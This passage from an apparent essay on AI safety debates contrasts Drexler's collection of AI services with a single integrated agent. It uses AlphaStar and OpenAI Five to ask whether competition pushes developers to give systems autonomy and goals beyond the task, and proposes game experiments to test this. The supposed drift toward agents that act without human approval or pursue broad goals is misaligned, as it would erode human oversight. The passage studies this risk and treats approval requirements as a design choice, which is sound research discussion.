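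Barak's division doesn't remove the competitive pressure that Gwern describes. One commenter replied that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent, and that competition encourages people to do so. But if most of the intelligence is in the predictor, developers can still choose how much freedom to give the system they build around it. They could let it move a Stalker without approval but require approval for a change of plan.

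### What the games can settle

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five show that an AI can beat professionals in a fast, complicated contest without having general goals. Even if waiting for human approval is too slow in StarCraft battles, that is only a reason to let the AI control units without approval, not a reason to build an agent with goals outside the game.

The matches can't show whether a collection of services would lose to one integrated agent, because no such agent took part. An experimenter could train one network on a dozen games and a separate specialist for each, with the same total computing power and the same time limit per action, then introduce a new game. If the single network learned it faster than a new specialist and played just as well, that would support Ngo's view that shared abilities favour integration, while a better result from the specialist would support Drexler.

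Even a win for the single network would be evidence about general ability rather than general goals. A system could learn any game within an hour and still be trained only to win the current match. Drexler similarly thinks that AIs can learn human-like skills without having human-like life goals. To find out whether competition also favours broader goals, the experimenter would need a contest in which teams benefit from preparing for later matches, such as a season in which they can save resources from one match to the next.
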